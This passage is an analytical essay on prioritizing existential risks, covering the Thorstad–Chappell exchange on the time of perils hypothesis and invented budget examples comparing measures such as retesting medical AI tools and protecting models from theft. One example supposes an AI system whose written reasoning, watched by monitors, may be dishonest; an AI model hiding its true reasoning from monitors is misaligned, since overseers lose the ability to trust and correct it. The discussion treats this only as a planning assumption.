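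Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) answered on 26 December, responding also to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad objects that neither critic gives much reason for the 1%. The hypothesis combines several claims, including that risk is 10 to 20% this century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. Thorstad thinks it isn't obvious that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, or even 10^−15.

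Anyone can invent other futures with high stakes. Thorstad imagines one in which everybody spends eternity tied up and listening to Christmas carols, and he would assign it a probability below 10^−100. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very improbable, because they contradict one another. If an argument depends on four independent claims with a 1% chance each, the chance that all four are true is one in 100 million. Multiplying by that chance reduces an estimate of 100 million lives to a single life, but still leaves 10^20 lives from an estimate of 10^28.

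Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misrepresented the original point, which was about how expected value works. Thorstad's paper had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value. The case for reducing existential risk is undermined only if the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Chappell also objected that Thorstad's low starting probability needs as much support as anyone else's higher one. Thorstad answered on 29 December that academic readers already understand how uncertainty works, and that the paper gave no probability because its arguments didn't support a particular number. Another commenter, David Mathers, found the comparison with Christmas carols unfair, since most people want to avoid disasters and may keep working toward a safer world, while hardly anyone wants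 carols to go on forever.

The table above gives a way to measure how much is at stake between them. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance to the most favorable case, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.7 centuries

which is 17 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. The favorable case adds as much as the other one when its probability is about 1 in 1,600. At one in a million, it adds almost nothing. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and with these numbers it doesn't require a future of 10^52 people. Whether 1% is reasonable remains a question about the world, and Thorstad is right that writing down a number doesn't answer it. For AI, the most useful evidence would concern whether the danger ends once people have built advanced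 systems safely.

### Choosing measures instead of risks

For most risks in a register, a risk's size differs from how much it can be reduced, even if the assessor ignores the distant future. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, for example, experts expected moderate precautions to help much more against competitive dynamics than against environmental harm, but they didn't estimate what the precautions would cost.

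Cost matters because a budget pays for measures, and one measure can affect several risks. Cox, the critic of risk matrices, argued in a 2009 paper on hazard-ranking systems that funding a priority list from the top down generally fails to buy the largest reduction in risk. Finding the best set of measures requires more information than a score for each hazard contains.

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on the invented register. Over thirty years, risk A has 2,700 expected deaths, B has 30,000 and C has 950,000. The government can choose from four measures, whose costs and effects are also invented:

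| Measure | Cost | Effect | Deaths prevented | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest medical AI tools | $10 million | Removes 80% of A | 2,160 | 216 |
| Strengthen the power grid | $60 million | Removes 30% of B | 9,000 | 150 |
| Study how to control far more capable AI | $100 million | Removes 0.5% of C | 4,750 | 48 |
| Protect AI models from theft | $40 million | Removes 20% of B and 0.3% of C | 8,850 | 221 |

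C is by far the largest risk, so a government that follows the register spends everything on studying control and prevents 4,750 deaths. It would prevent 11,010 if it first bought the measures that prevent the most deaths per dollar, which are protecting models and then retesting medical tools. But that leaves $50 million, which is too little to strengthen the grid. The best plan is to protect the models and strengthen the grid, which costs exactly $100 million and prevents 16,050 deaths. Together these measures remove 0.3% of C and 44% of B (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), rather than 50% of B, because either measure alone would have stopped some of the same attacks.

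Protecting models is a good purchase only because it reduces both B and C. An official responsible for B alone would credit it with preventing 6,000 deaths and find it no better per dollar than strengthening the grid. An official responsible for C alone would credit it with preventing 2,850 and might reject it. If each department manages only its own row of a risk register, a measure like this can easily go unfunded.

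The best plan also depends on how much of C the study would remove. If it removed more than 1.7% instead of 0.5%, the study alone would prevent more deaths than any other affordable plan, and the largest risk would deserve the first effort. The effect of safety research is a guess, so that estimate could easily be off by a factor of three or four. The size of C still matters, because removing even a tiny fraction of so large a risk could be worth $100 million.

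### Measures that fail together

Cox was especially concerned with measures that might fail and whose success is correlated. Suppose a funder has $100 million and can choose among three ways to prevent AI disasters, each costing $50 million. P and Q both monitor an AI system's written reasoning. There is a 50% chance that this reasoning is honest. If it is, P and Q would each save 1,000 lives, and otherwise neither would save any. R limits what the system can access. It has a 50% chance of working, independently of P and Q, and would save 900 lives if it works.

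Ranked one at a time, P and Q tie for first and R comes last. Funding P and Q saves 1,000 lives on average but has a 50% chance of saving nobody. Funding P and R saves 950 on average and has only a 25% chance of saving nobody. A funder who cares only about the average should choose P and Q, but a more cautious one could reasonably give up 50 expected lives for a better chance of saving somebody.

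If P and Q would stop the same disasters, Q adds nothing once P is in place. The pair then saves 500 lives on average, while P and R save 950 if R stops different disasters. Even a funder who gives no weight to caution should then choose P and R, although the ranking of the individual measures hasn't changed.

### Acting now or waiting

A risk may be cheapest to reduce while it is still small. C has only a 0.001% chance of happening in each of the first ten years, so it looks like a risk to leave until later if we rank by present probability. Suppose a safeguard against C costs $100 million to build into data centers now and $500 million to add in ten years. A government that waits will know by then whether it needs the safeguard. If the government now sees a 10% chance of needing it, waiting has an expected cost of $50 million and seems better. At 30%, the expected cost of waiting is $150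 million, so the government should build now. The two options have the same expected cost at 20%.

This assumes that the information arrives before the danger. Suppose waiting brings a 1% chance that C's dangerous period begins a year before anyone notices, and that the safeguard would have prevented the disaster completely. If there is a 0.5% chance of 10 million deaths in that year, waiting adds 500 expected deaths. Even if the government would pay only $1 million to prevent each death, it would pay $500 million to prevent them all, ten times the $50 million it hoped to save by waiting.

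Waiting makes more sense when money can grow in the meantime. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, $100 million becomes $163 million in ten years. A funder who only wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should then wait if each dollar's effect will fall by less than about 39% over that time. A fall that small is plausible for some long-running problems, but much less so for the design of AI systems that companies are building now. There is also little reason to delay work on risk A, because engineers can already find the faults in medical tools and each year without action leads to about 90 deaths.

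The government could also pay for better information. In the case where building now and waiting cost the same, suppose a $5 million study would establish within a year whether the safeguard is necessary, and building it next year would cost $120 million. The expected cost falls from $100 million to $29 million, which is $5 million for the study plus a 20% chance of spending $120 million on the safeguard. For a risk like C, though, researchers may not be able to settle the question in a year, because C depends on a system that doesn't exist yet.
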